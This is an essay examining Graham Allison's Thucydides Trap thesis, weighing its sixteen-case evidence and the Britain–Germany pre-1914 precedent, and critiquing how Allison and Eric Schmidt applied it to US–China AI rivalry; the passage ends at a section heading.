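# The Thucydides Trap and the Anglo-German precedent in arguments about US–China AI rivalry

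## What the Thucydides Trap claims and what evidence supports it

The Thucydides Trap is the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's name for the structural stress, often ending in war, that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power. Allison uses the idea to warn about the United States and China, and he treats Britain and Germany before 1914 as a leading precedent. He, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others have since applied the idea to the two countries' rivalry in artificial intelligence. Politicians also use the phrase, including Xi Jinping, who raised it with Donald Trump in May 2026 and again in September.

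The name comes from the Athenian historian Thucydides, who wrote the main surviving account of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC) between Athens, a naval and trading power, and Sparta, the leading land power of southern Greece. Early in the account, he distinguishes the complaints each side made publicly from what he considered the real cause. In the translation Allison uses, he wrote that the rise of Athens and "the fear that this instilled in Sparta" made war inevitable.

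Before Allison, the novelist Herman Wouk (1980) asked in *Sadness and Hope*, a lecture at the US Naval War College, how the nuclear superpowers could break out of a "Thucydidean trap". He meant that they still behaved like the quarrelsome Greeks. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, traces Allison's version in print to January 2011, when a New York Times correspondent credited him with the term. Allison set it out in the Financial Times in August 2012, in The Atlantic in September 2015, and in the book *Destined for War* in May 2017.

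In the book he defines the trap as "severe structural stress caused when a rising power threatens to upend a ruling one". Mira Rapp-Hooper quotes this definition in Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of four reviews. The Atlantic essay, which Harvard's Belfer Center hosts as *The Thucydides Trap*, attributes the stress to two things. The rising power feels more important and more entitled, and wants "greater say and sway", and this produces "fear, insecurity, and determination to defend the status quo" in the ruling power.

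War can start even if neither side wants it. Allison argues that much of the danger comes from third parties. Each rival strengthens its alliances against the other, and those alliances then tie it to its allies' quarrels. When the second-tier cities of Corinth and Corcyra fought, Sparta felt it had to help Corinth, which left Athens little choice but to back Corcyra. If Athens and Sparta had felt secure, they might have contained the dispute.

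Judging by the historical record, Allison writes in the Belfer Center essay, war between the United States and China "is more likely than not". He also writes that it is not inevitable, and that four of his sixteen historical rivalries passed without war. History News Network's *The Other Thucydides' Trap* quotes him as saying that war is "almost always the result", which overstates his own count of twelve wars in sixteen cases. But he does not predict an unavoidable war, though he is commonly accused of it. Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado and his most persistent critic, acknowledges this in RSIS's *Thucydides' Trap*, a short commentary.

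### Power transition theory and preventive war

Political scientists had worked on a similar idea for nearly sixty years before the book. Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski began in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears parity with the leading state. The theory is more specific than Allison's claim. Organski's followers set the start of parity at 80% of the leading state's power, and Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler measured power by gross national product. Dissatisfaction is a separate condition, since the theory holds that satisfied powers do not fight. It also holds that the challenger starts the war, although its supporters have never agreed on when. Organski first said that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader, but in 1980 he and Kugler said that it attacks afterward.

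Allison sets no threshold of parity, leaves open who strikes first, and puts more weight on the ruling power's fear. These choices let his idea cover more of history but make it harder to refute. Some specialists in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020) come close to accusing him of repackaging the older theory, and Jack Levy, a scholar of the causes of war, is surprised that Allison's project does not acknowledge that theory.

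Levy also identifies a problem with the older theory. A rising state has good reason to wait, because it can bargain or fight from a better position later. The ruling power has the opposite incentive, so it may choose preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

A simple calculation shows when that choice makes sense. Suppose two powers contest a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If the ruling power fights now, it wins with probability p₁ and keeps the prize in both periods. If it waits, it would win a later war with probability p₂. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by c.

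- War now is worth 2p₁ − c.
- Peace is worth at most 1 now, plus the larger of 0 and p₂ − c later.

The 1 is the whole prize, which is the most the rising power could offer today. The second term is what the ruling power can count on tomorrow, when its rival will be stronger and will have to offer only as much as the ruling power could get by fighting.

If p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.3 and c = 0.1, war yields 1.3 and peace 1.2, so the ruling power attacks even though its rival has offered it everything for now. If power shifts more slowly, so that p₂ is 0.5, peace yields 1.4 and the ruling power no longer has a reason to attack. With these values of p₁ and c, the choice switches at p₂ = 0.4. Raising the cost of war makes no difference at first, because it lowers the value of fighting later as much as the value of fighting now. With p₂ at 0.3, war remains the better choice until c exceeds 0.4, which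 is why nuclear weapons matter to the argument.

A believable promise would also prevent the war. Suppose the rising power could bind itself to leave its rival 0.4 of the prize in the second period. Both would then do better than by fighting now. The ruling power would get 1.4 from peace, and the rising power would get 0.6, compared with 0.5 from war if it also loses 0.1 by fighting. But once the second period arrives, the rising power has to leave only 0.2 to keep the ruling power from fighting, and nothing forces it to leave more. This mechanism therefore leads to war only if power shifts quickly and the rising power cannot commit itself to restraint.

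The calculation also depends on estimates. A ruling power that puts p₂ at 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 will start a war worth 1.3 to it and give up a peace worth 1.4. This gives Allison's emphasis on fear some theoretical support, even if one doubts his cases.

It is less clear how often states have acted this way. In Jackson's roundtable, Rapp-Hooper accepts that preventive motives played a part in many great-power wars but finds it hard to name one in which a declining power attacked a rising one for that reason alone. Levy treats preventive war as one way a power shift can lead to war and an attack by the rising power as another. Allison's definition covers both, as well as wars in which an ally's quarrel draws the two powers in.

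### The sixteen cases

Allison's evidence is the case file, a list of rivalries since about 1500 that his team at the Belfer Center compiled. The center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how the team compiled it. The team started with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and surveys by political scientists, and noted every contest they describe between a major ruling power and a major rising one. It then compared these descriptions with leading accounts of each contest and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians.

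A rivalry counted only if the balance of power shifted rapidly towards a rival that could displace the ruling power, either in a region or in a domain such as sea power. The outcome counted as war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team had no common measure of the shift in power. It acknowledges on its methodology page that no agreed measure of national power exists, and that assessing it means judging culture, ideology and the competence of governments as well as output.

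Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* reports twelve wars in sixteen rivalries:

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War |
| First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War |
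| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | War |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | War |
| Mid-19th century | France, United Kingdom | Russia | War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China, Russia | Japan | War |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | War |
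| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, United Kingdom | Germany | War |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onward | United Kingdom, France | Germany | No war |

The summaries also explain why some rivalries did not end in war. Columbus's voyages very quickly made Spain a rival to Portugal's overseas empire, and the two countries came close to war. Neither could easily afford another one, and the pope's arbitration carried the threat of excommunication, which would have damaged either crown's legitimacy at home. They divided the new lands by treaty in 1494.

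War in twelve of sixteen cases is a rate of 75%, but so few cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying war rates that would fit such a result, runs from about 48% to 93%. Because that range includes 50%, even Allison's modest "more likely than not" falls just short of the usual statistical standard. The real uncertainty is wider, because this calculation treats the cases as independent, yet England or Britain is a party to eight of them and Germany is the rising power in four.

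Allison does not claim much for the statistics. The fifth criticism he takes up in his book's appendix, "Seven Straw Men", is that the case file "offers too small a data set". Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, reads this as an acknowledgement that the work might not withstand statistical scrutiny. According to the methodology page, however, the team sought "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample, so ordinary worries about selection do not arise. If so, the 75% rate of war is simply the historical record. But using it to judge a seventeenth rivalry assumes that the same process is at work there, which brings back the uncertainty. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* adds that only the two world wars and the Cold War approach the scale of the US–China contest. That leaves three cases, two of which were wars, and these are too few to support an estimate.

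### What counts as a case

The percentage also depends on decisions about what to count, as Joseph Nye, a Harvard colleague of Allison's, objected in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017). In Allison's list, the Hapsburg–Ottoman entry covers three separate periods of war between 1526 and 1699 but counts once, while Germany's wars with France in 1870 and with Britain in 1914 count separately. The First World War is also a doubtful fit because Germany's fear of Russia helped cause it, along with Britain's fear of Germany, as Nye notes in *Inevitability and War* (2014).

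Allison says in his defense that his team followed the leading historians and avoided original interpretations. That fairly answers the suspicion that he bent history to fit, but it doesn't settle where one case ends and the next begins. It also introduces a bias, since historians of great-power politics probably pay more attention to rivalries that ended in war. In *The Rise of China* (2020), Nye called the metaphor an important warning despite the contested numbers, but in a later article, *How not to deal with a rising China*, he called the analogy misleading.

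Chan (2018), in *More Than One Trap*, asks why the list includes Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France in the 1990s but leaves out China's peaceful overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Adding those four cases would lower the rate to twelve in twenty, or 60%. He also doubts that Japan was a great power by 1904, or anywhere near parity in 1941, when its own leaders knew the United States was eight or nine times stronger. A skeptic who decides that the wars Japan began in those years and the First World War did not come from the trap could recode all three as non-wars, which gives nine in sixteen, or 56%, or drop them, which gives nine in thirteen, or 69%. None of these figures is the right one, but their spread shows how much the 75% depends on judgment. The Belfer team describes the list as work in progress and invites additions.

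Chan's objection about causes is harder to answer. Allison offers one explanation without testing it against others, such as geography, arms races, alliances or types of government. Causation may sometimes run the other way, since wars change the balance of power. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 looks like an example. Allison himself says in the Belfer Center essay that Bismarck found war with France useful for rallying support for German unification, which was a large part of what made Germany a rising power. Allison acknowledges that every case has competing interpretations and differs from the others in many ways, but he holds that what they have in common still matters.

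To show that power shifts make war more likely, Allison would need to compare his cases with great-power rivalries in which relative strength stayed steady, and he has not done so. If 75% of those rivalries also ended in war, the power shift would explain nothing, but if 25% did, he would have a strong case even with so few examples. The claim to have covered the entire universe of cases doesn't help, because a complete list of power shifts contains no rivalries without one. The methodology page reports that only six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 meet the project's criteria, though the world wars are among them. But a count of wars doesn't show how often rivalries without a power shift ended in war. In both the earlier article and *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), Chan concludes that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Levy agrees in DiCicco and colleagues' roundtable,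 but adds that a factor can be neither and still raise the odds of war a great deal, which is the point that matters most for Allison's argument.

In his review *There is no Thucydides Trap*, Arthur Waldron, a historian of China, points out that rising Japan attacked Russia in 1904, not the reverse, and that Japan attacked the United States in 1941. In the 1930s, the powers that Germany threatened could not even form an alliance against it. These examples are good evidence against the idea that ruling powers usually launch preventive wars. They are weaker evidence against Allison's argument, because his definition does not specify who attacks first and his cases include attacks by both sides. Francis I of France, the ruling power, pushed his allies to invade Hapsburg lands, while Sweden, the rising power, landed troops in Germany in 1630. The Swedish king justified the landing as forestalling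 a Hapsburg threat, so a rising power can also fight for preventive reasons.

### The dispute over Thucydides' own war

The original example, Athens and Sparta, is no better supported than the later ones, partly because the translation is disputed. Neville Morley, a classicist writing in Jackson's roundtable, notes that Thucydides' word means "compelled" or "forced" rather than "inevitable". He thinks this weaker verb suits Allison's argument that war is likely but avoidable. An essay published by E-International Relations also objects to "rise", because the Greek phrase means the Athenians were "becoming great".

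Donald Kagan, a Yale historian who wrote four volumes on the war, objected on factual grounds, arguing that Athenian power was not growing in the years before 431 BC. In Nye's summary of his argument, Athenian growth did cause an earlier war, but the peace of 445 BC had let the balance settle, and Sparta feared a revolt of its own slaves more than it feared Athens. Kagan blamed the second war on a series of bad decisions. Corinth misjudged how Athens would respond over Corcyra, and the Athenian leader Pericles overreacted by cutting off the trade of Sparta's ally Megara and giving the city of Potidaea an ultimatum.

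Waldron goes too far in taking Kagan to have proved that the trap does not exist. Thucydides is nearly the only detailed source for these events, and, as Morley says, one historian's disagreement with him does not settle the matter. The disagreement does mean that Allison cannot treat Thucydides' sentence as an established finding. The Belfer Center methodology page partly answers this by saying that perceptions of power matter as well as power itself. If the Spartans believed Athens was still gaining power, their fear could have led to war as Thucydides says. But he gives no direct evidence that they believed this, as Rosemary Foot points out in the same roundtable as Morley.

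There is better evidence for a belief that war was inevitable. When Corcyra asked Athens for an alliance, its envoys argued that war was coming and that Athens should enter it with Corcyra's fleet on its side. Thucydides reports that most Athenians also thought war was bound to come, and they accepted the alliance. Nye concludes that this belief did much to cause the war. Allison accepts much of this. Near the end of his book, in a passage Foot quotes, he writes that the Athenians chose freely and that "different choices would have produced different results". Foot finds this hard to reconcile with Allison's emphasis on structural stress earlier in the book.

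## Britain and Germany before 1914: how well the case fits

Allison calls Germany's challenge to Britain the "closest analogue" to the present US–China rivalry, as quoted in *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens*, Maurer's (2017) review of the book.

His account begins with industry. Between 1860 and 1913, according to the Belfer Center's case file, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% to 14.8%, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Germany produced half as much steel as Britain before unification and twice as much by 1914. The political challenge came after 1890, when Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who had never been an enthusiastic imperialist. Wilhelm wanted Germany to be a world power, and for that he needed a navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built him a fleet to win Britain's respect, but it frightened the British. Britain built more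 ships than Germany and drew closer to France and Russia, and Germans came to feel encircled. When a Balkan crisis set the alliances against each other in 1914, Britain fought to stop Germany from dominating the continent.

### The Crowe memorandum

Allison's main evidence of British fear is a long memorandum on relations with France and Germany that Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk in the Foreign Office, completed on 1 January 1907. Crowe had a German mother, went to school in Germany and came to England only at eighteen, as Eric Fleury and Holly James recount in an essay for Classics of Strategy. He wrote the memorandum a few months after the Algeciras conference of 1906, where most of Europe opposed Germany's challenge to French influence in Morocco.

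In his essay on the Belfer Center's website, Allison sums up Crowe's conclusion as "Capability was key". He follows Henry Kissinger, who took Crowe to mean that German naval supremacy would threaten Britain whatever Germany intended. Crowe's text only partly supports this reading.

In the passages published as *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England* (1907), Crowe argues that Britain needed command of the sea because it was an island that lived by overseas trade. Other countries would naturally fear such power and might combine against Britain unless it used that power to protect their independence and keep trade open. Britain therefore had to oppose any state that tried to dictate to the rest of Europe, and Crowe wrote that this opposition "assumes almost the form of a law of nature". This is close to Allison's structural stress, but it applies to states that seek domination, not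 to every state that grows.

Crowe then went through twenty years of disputes over African colonies, Samoa, China and the Boer republics. He found no serious conflict of interest behind them, since Britain had met nearly every German demand. He thought Britain had older and more genuine quarrels with France, Russia and the United States. In this part of his case, he blamed the friction on "the direct action of the German Government" and compared Germany to a professional blackmailer.

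Crowe offered two explanations for that conduct. Germany might be seeking political hegemony and supremacy at sea, which would ultimately threaten Britain's existence. Or it might have no fixed plan, and its behavior might reflect "a vague, confused, and unpractical statesmanship". Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, because a government that meant to overthrow British power would have kept Britain friendly until its fleet was ready, and Germany had done the opposite. But he decided that Britain did not have to choose between the two. Aimless expansion could become deliberate at any stage, and a Germany that came to dominate Europe without planning to would be just as dangerous as one that had planned it.

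Allison is right that capability mattered more to Crowe than intention, but he presents the first hypothesis as Crowe's central question and leaves out the second. *The Tinderbox*, an essay by the Dominican naval officer Alcántara Gil, goes further and quotes the first hypothesis as Crowe's own view. Allison also writes that Germany would "soon" build as powerful a navy as it could afford, whereas Crowe wrote only that Germany would be wise to do so under either hypothesis.

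Crowe did not want to stop Germany's rise either, arguing that a weak Germany would leave France and Russia too strong. He opposed telling Germany how many ships to build, because that would only encourage it to build more. Instead, he wanted Britain to lay down two ships for every German one, stop making concessions without getting something in return, and resist only when Germany's actions harmed British or allied interests. Fleury and James point out that Crowe gave no criteria for the difficult task of telling legitimate growth from a threat.

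Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, wrote a rebuttal in February 1907, disputing Crowe's version of several incidents and recalling occasions when Germany had been helpful. He wrote that Germany's restlessness and touchiness were unsurprising, since it had been a united great power for only 35 years and had hostile neighbors on two sides. He suggested that to foreigners reading British newspapers, the empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, screaming whenever anyone came near its fingers or toes. He thought Britain could not hold down a great and growing nation, and that it would be a misfortune if Germans came to expect British opposition wherever they turned.

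Sanderson was describing the ruling power's side of Allison's trap and warning his own government against it. Crowe wrote in the margins that years of concessions had not won Germany's friendship, although he agreed with much of Sanderson's closing advice. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and other senior ministers. Sanderson's successor, Charles Hardinge, told Grey he intended to do nothing further with the reply.

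Historians disagree about whether Crowe foresaw the conflict or helped to bring it about by hardening official attitudes. The exchange supports Allison's argument by showing that fear of Germany's rise was real and reached the top of the government. It also shows that two experienced officials disagreed about how much danger that rise posed, so the shift in power did not by itself determine Britain's response.

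### The naval race

The naval race grew out of the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900, as the naval historian Dirk Bönker explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Tirpitz planned to have two capital ships, the largest kind of warship, for every three British ones. He reasoned that such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that this risk would push Britain to accept Germany as an equal.

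German leaders feared that Britain might destroy their fleet in a preventive strike before it was ready, though no strike came. Bernhard von Bülow, the chancellor, advised patience. In a memorandum that Maurer quotes, he compared Germany's position to that of the Athenians, who had to finish their Long Walls before Sparta could stop them. Wilhelm replied that he had often used the same example. So German leaders drew on this part of Greek history to plan their challenge.

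According to 1914-1918-online, British planners worried more about France and Russia as naval rivals than about Germany until well after 1906. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much more powerful than its predecessors that navies began to measure their strength in "dreadnoughts". This gave Germany a chance to compete in a new type of ship. Its navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised that to four a year for the next four years.

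The British navy scare followed in 1909, when the public began to suspect that Germany was secretly building ships even faster. The Liberal government would have preferred to spend the money on social reform, but it ordered a massive building program and raised taxes to pay for it. Germany's political system made new taxes much harder to pass, and critics inside and outside the government wanted to put the army first again.

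Attempts to negotiate a limit failed. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912, while Germany was preparing another navy bill. Britain wanted to keep its lead at a lower cost, which offered Germany little, and Tirpitz could block any compromise the chancellor might have accepted. Alcántara Gil notes that Germany had offered in 1909 to slow its building if Britain would promise neutrality in a continental war. He takes Britain's refusal as a sign that the fleet was not its main concern. That is plausible, but Britain may also have refused because it expected to win the race anyway.

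When war came in August 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany would have needed 30 to meet Tirpitz's ratio, and Britain would have needed 52 to meet Crowe's standard of two to one. Britain's lead was narrower than the word "victory" suggests, but Tirpitz had built the fleet to extract concessions from Britain, and it had failed to do so. By then Germany had turned back to its army, which it enlarged in 1912 and 1913.

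Bönker concludes that Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it began and that the race did not cause the decision for war. The timing also fits Allison's argument poorly. If British fear of losing command of the sea had led directly to war, the most likely year would have been 1909, when that fear peaked and Britain could still have struck first.

### Britain's other rising power

In the same years, Britain gave way to the United States, a larger rising power. The American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the entire British Empire by 1916, according to the Belfer Center. The US Navy nearly tripled in tonnage between 1900 and 1910. According to figures Alcántara Gil takes from Paul Kennedy, Britain had about 2.7 million tons of warships at the height of the arms race, Germany had 1.3 million and the United States had 0.9 million. Alcántara Gil asks why the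 American fleet did not also lead to war.

Britain's relations with the United States were not especially friendly. In January 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that war with the United States had become "something more than a possibility". He later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power. This was the reasoning behind preventive war, but the opportunity had passed. By 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought that Britain would certainly lose a war with the United States and that preparing for one was a waste of time.

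So the British Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the rule that the Royal Navy must match the next two largest fleets combined. The government also accepted American demands over Canada's borders, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal, and got almost nothing in return.

The writings of the Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, show how differently the British saw the United States and Germany. In 1901 he wrote that the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. A year later he wrote that Germany was building its fleet with a war against Britain in mind.

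Geography explains much of the contrast. The German fleet lay just across the North Sea, and a German victory on the continent would have given Europe's strongest army control of the coast opposite Britain. American power threatened British interests an ocean away, in a region where Britain had no allies. The German threat also gave Britain a reason to settle with Washington, so the two entries in the case file are not independent.

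Allison counts the rise of the United States relative to Britain as one of his peaceful cases. It happened in the same period as Germany's rise, and the United States gained more on Britain than Germany did. The shift in power therefore cannot explain why Britain fought Germany and accommodated the United States. Distance, the chances of winning and the rising power's conduct explain the difference better.

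### Germany's fear of Russia

The war of 1914 began with a dispute in which Britain had little part. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia, which Russia supported. Germany promised to back whatever Austria-Hungary chose to do, a pledge known as the "blank check".

The Belfer Center gives two main reasons for that promise, and neither concerns Britain. German leaders feared that Austria-Hungary, their only ally, would collapse if it did not crush its enemies in the Balkans. They also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. Russia had announced a large army expansion in 1913, and observers expected its army to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilize, which it assumed would take six weeks. New railways built with French money were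 about to cut that to two weeks. Nye doubts this case partly because of Germany's fear of Russia, and he also points to Austria-Hungary's fear of Slavic nationalism.

Allison's team acknowledges much of this. In its case file, the team describes "a second Thucydides Trap between Germany and a rising Russia" and blames the two rivalries together for turning a Balkan conflict into a continental war.

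Germany's rivalry with Russia gives the theory some of its best evidence. It fits the logic of preventive war better than the Anglo-German rivalry does. German leaders believed they could win a war now but not in a few years, and many of them said so. Russia had no convincing way to promise that it would not use its future strength.

But adding Russia's rise makes the roles inconsistent. The case file's heading for the First World War lists Germany as the rising power and Russia as a supporter of the ruling one, whereas in the explanation of how the war began, Germany is the established power and Russia is the rising one. Europe had several great powers growing at different speeds, so a historian who looks for a suitable pair after a war has started will nearly always find one, and hardly any war could then count against the theory.

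A fair test would have to identify the pairs in advance and include those that stayed at peace. Britain and Russia would be one such pair. Russia's recovery and its position in Asia gave Britain reason to worry, yet the two settled their main disputes in 1907 and fought on the same side in 1914.

The second trap also changes the lesson of 1914, because the most dangerous state in it was an established land power that feared a neighbor's growth. Anyone who compares China with Germany in 1914 then has to say whether China resembles Germany as Britain's challenger or Germany as a power afraid of Russia.

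### A rising power that fears it has peaked

In *Danger Zone* (2022), the historian Hal Brands and the political scientist Michael Beckley argue instead that a rising power is most dangerous when it has grown fast, acquired large ambitions, and then sees its growth slow or its rivals close in. Levy's point that a rising state has good reason to wait does not apply to one that thinks its best years are ending, and such a state may gamble. In a review of Allison's book, Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, argued much like Levy that if China mainly wants a stronger position in its own region, it can be patient while its economic pull grows.

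German behavior fits this pattern fairly well. Bülow counseled patience while he expected the fleet to grow stronger. By 1914 the naval challenge had failed, Britain had moved closer to France and Russia, and the Russian army was expanding. According to 1914-1918-online, the naval defeat added to German elites' panic about losing their country's place as a world power, and that panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July.

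German industry is a weaker fit, because it had not stalled and Germany had passed Britain in manufacturing by 1913. Germany's military outlook had deteriorated, above all against Russia, and Allison's second trap covers the same fear. Still, Allison's warning sign is a closing gap between two powers, whereas Brands and Beckley's is a rising power's loss of confidence in its future. Brands and Beckley better explain why Germany took the risk when it did in 1914, although a power's peak is much easier to identify afterward than at the time.

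### Britain's decision to fight

The naval race explains more about Britain's part in the war. It drew Britain out of its isolation from continental affairs, made public opinion hostile to Germany, and gave naval planners reason to prepare a blockade. Even so, the Liberal cabinet was at first divided over what to do in the final crisis. Maurer argues that the German army's drive through Belgium toward Paris persuaded the Liberals to fight, and he faults Allison for paying too little attention to that offensive.

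Britain still feared German power, as Allison says. If Germany defeated France, it would dominate the continent, and a navy backed by that much territory and industry would be far more dangerous than the one Britain had outbuilt. Without the naval race, Britain might have had looser ties to France and might have stayed out of the war, at least at first. But Austria-Hungary would still have had its quarrel with Serbia, and Germany would still have feared Russia.

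## How Allison, Schmidt and others applied the reasoning to AI

Allison's main essay on artificial intelligence, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020), makes almost no use of this history. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on strategy. The essay's stated purpose is "to sound an alarm".

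The argument has four premises. AI will largely determine which country is richer and stronger. China has already caught up with the United States in AI and is on course to overtake it. The contest is part of a wider rivalry between a rising power and a ruling one. Nuclear weapons stabilized the Cold War, but nobody has found anything that would do the same for an AI arms race, in which each side speeds up because it fears the other's lead. Allison and Schmidt do not predict that the race will end in war.

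### AI and national power

The first premise makes a fairly modest claim about the economy. Allison and Schmidt expect AI to change commerce and security over two decades about as much as semiconductors, computers and the web did over the previous quarter century. Those were general-purpose technologies, which add to national power by spreading through the whole economy. A country can benefit from such a technology without always leading in it.

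Allison and Schmidt make a much stronger claim about war, that AI will dominate humans in "any structured contest between offense and defense" and that the side with the best AI will win. They infer this from AI's speed and its record in games. A fighter pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and a pilot who completes this cycle faster can dodge a missile and fire at where the opponent is about to be. AI can run the cycle many times faster than a person. DeepMind's programs had already beaten the best human players at Go and done very well at the video game StarCraft.

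The games are weak evidence for this premise. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can learn it by playing millions of games. An air duel is somewhat similar, but a war is much less so. The games also matched machines against people, whereas the premise requires the best AI to beat the second-best by a margin that matters in battle.

Their account of China's motives is more persuasive. They argue that the Communist Party sees AI as a way to govern 1.4 billion people and so stay in power. If so, China has a reason to keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and American restraint alone would not end the race.

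The first premise has since become American policy. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration assumed in its July 2025 action plan that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic and military advantages. Adam Segal is more cautious in *The AI Balance of Power*. He expects AI to matter a great deal to geopolitics, but thinks the extent depends on the path the technology takes, and above all on whether larger models keep improving at a predictable rate.

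### China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor"

For the second premise, Allison and Schmidt compare the two countries on products, financial markets, research, competitions, talent and national conditions. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 116. China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. In 2018 China filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States, and Chinese teams took the top five places in that year's international facial recognition contest.

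In December 2021 Allison returned to the subject in *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), which covers AI and five other fields, including semiconductors and biotechnology. The report began as one of a set of memos for the incoming Biden administration, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Much of its AI chapter repeats the 2020 essay, in places word for word, with some numbers updated.

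| Indicator | 2020 essay | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat Pay users in China | 900 million | 900 million |
| Apple Pay users in the United States | 22 million | 44 million |
| Chinese mobile payments for each American dollar | $50 | $150 |
| Users of iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition firm | 700 million | 700 million |
| Chinese firms among the 20 most valuable internet companies | 9 | 7 |
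| Share of AI venture capital in 2018 | China 50%, US 40% | China 50%, US 40% |

Two of these indicators had moved in America's favor. The number of Americans using Apple Pay had doubled, and two Chinese companies had dropped out of the top twenty. The 2021 report nevertheless introduces the top-twenty figure with the same sentence as the 2020 essay, "Financial markets reflect these realities", and reaches the same conclusion about China.

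The report is also weak as independent confirmation of Schmidt and Allison's essay, because both express the same judgment that China is a "full-spectrum peer competitor." Allison and colleagues support this claim in the report by quoting Schmidt, but the phrase comes from the essay. Schmidt was also one of the report's external reviewers. The report discloses all this in its footnotes and acknowledgments.

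Most of the indicators measure how widely people use AI products, or how much talent and research a country produces, and are a poor guide to which country can build the most capable system. Allison and Schmidt underestimated how much this difference would matter. They wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power", and they regarded plentiful data as the main asset in applying AI, so they compared China's position to Saudi Arabia's in oil.

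### What the essay takes from history

Allison and Schmidt state the third premise in a single phrase, when they ask what an AI arms race would risk in a "Thucydidean" rivalry, with China rising "meteorically" and the United States as the "colossal" ruling power. They do not mention Sparta's fear, the sixteen cases or the way allies' quarrels can drag rivals into war. Allison has also described the relationship as a whole in these terms. Global Neighbours' *Graham Allison Sees Mutual Deterrence Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he spoke of a "rapidly rising China that seriously threatens America's colossal ruling position".

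The Belfer Center's case file allows for a rapid shift of power in a single domain, such as the sea. Allison and Schmidt could have linked AI to the theory better by arguing that it is another such domain, but they would then have had to show that a lead in AI lets one state displace another, as command of the sea once did.

In Allison's book, the ruling power's fear is half of what makes the situation dangerous, yet in the essay he sets out to make Americans more afraid. He could reasonably reply that an early alarm leads to investment and diplomacy, while a late one leads to panic, but the essay does not discuss this.

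Allison and Schmidt take most of their historical examples from the Cold War. In 1945 President Truman asked Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, to consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union before it disappeared. That attempt failed, but they ask whether the United States and China have reached a similar moment. They also cite the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the arms control treaties and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

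Allison and Schmidt cite Germany before 1914 for its submarines, saying it discovered what they could do "because it led in their development". British admirals learned this only in September 1914, when one U-boat sank three armored cruisers in a morning. By then Britain had spent its money on a largely obsolete battle fleet. Allison and Schmidt conclude that the country leading in AI will be the first to know which of today's weapons have become useless.

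The example does not match the size of the two submarine fleets. Britain entered the war with more than 70 submarines, the largest force in the world, and Germany had fewer than 30. Britain launched its first submarine in 1901, and the German navy received its first in 1906. Most of the British boats were small and suited only to coastal defense, but Britain also had long-range diesel submarines several years before Germany did. Some British admirals also saw the danger. John Fisher, who led the Royal Navy for much of the prewar decade, wrote in 1904 of an "immense impending revolution" in naval war.

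The three cruisers were old ships, patrolling slowly without a destroyer escort. Britain's modern battle fleet remained useful, confining the German surface fleet and supporting the blockade until the end of the war. Germany turned to submarine attacks on merchant shipping largely because its surface fleet could not break that blockade. Britain had more submarines, yet it was taken by surprise when Germany, the weaker naval power, found the most dangerous use for them. A country that leads in developing AI might likewise fail to foresee what AI will do in war.

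### No known plateau

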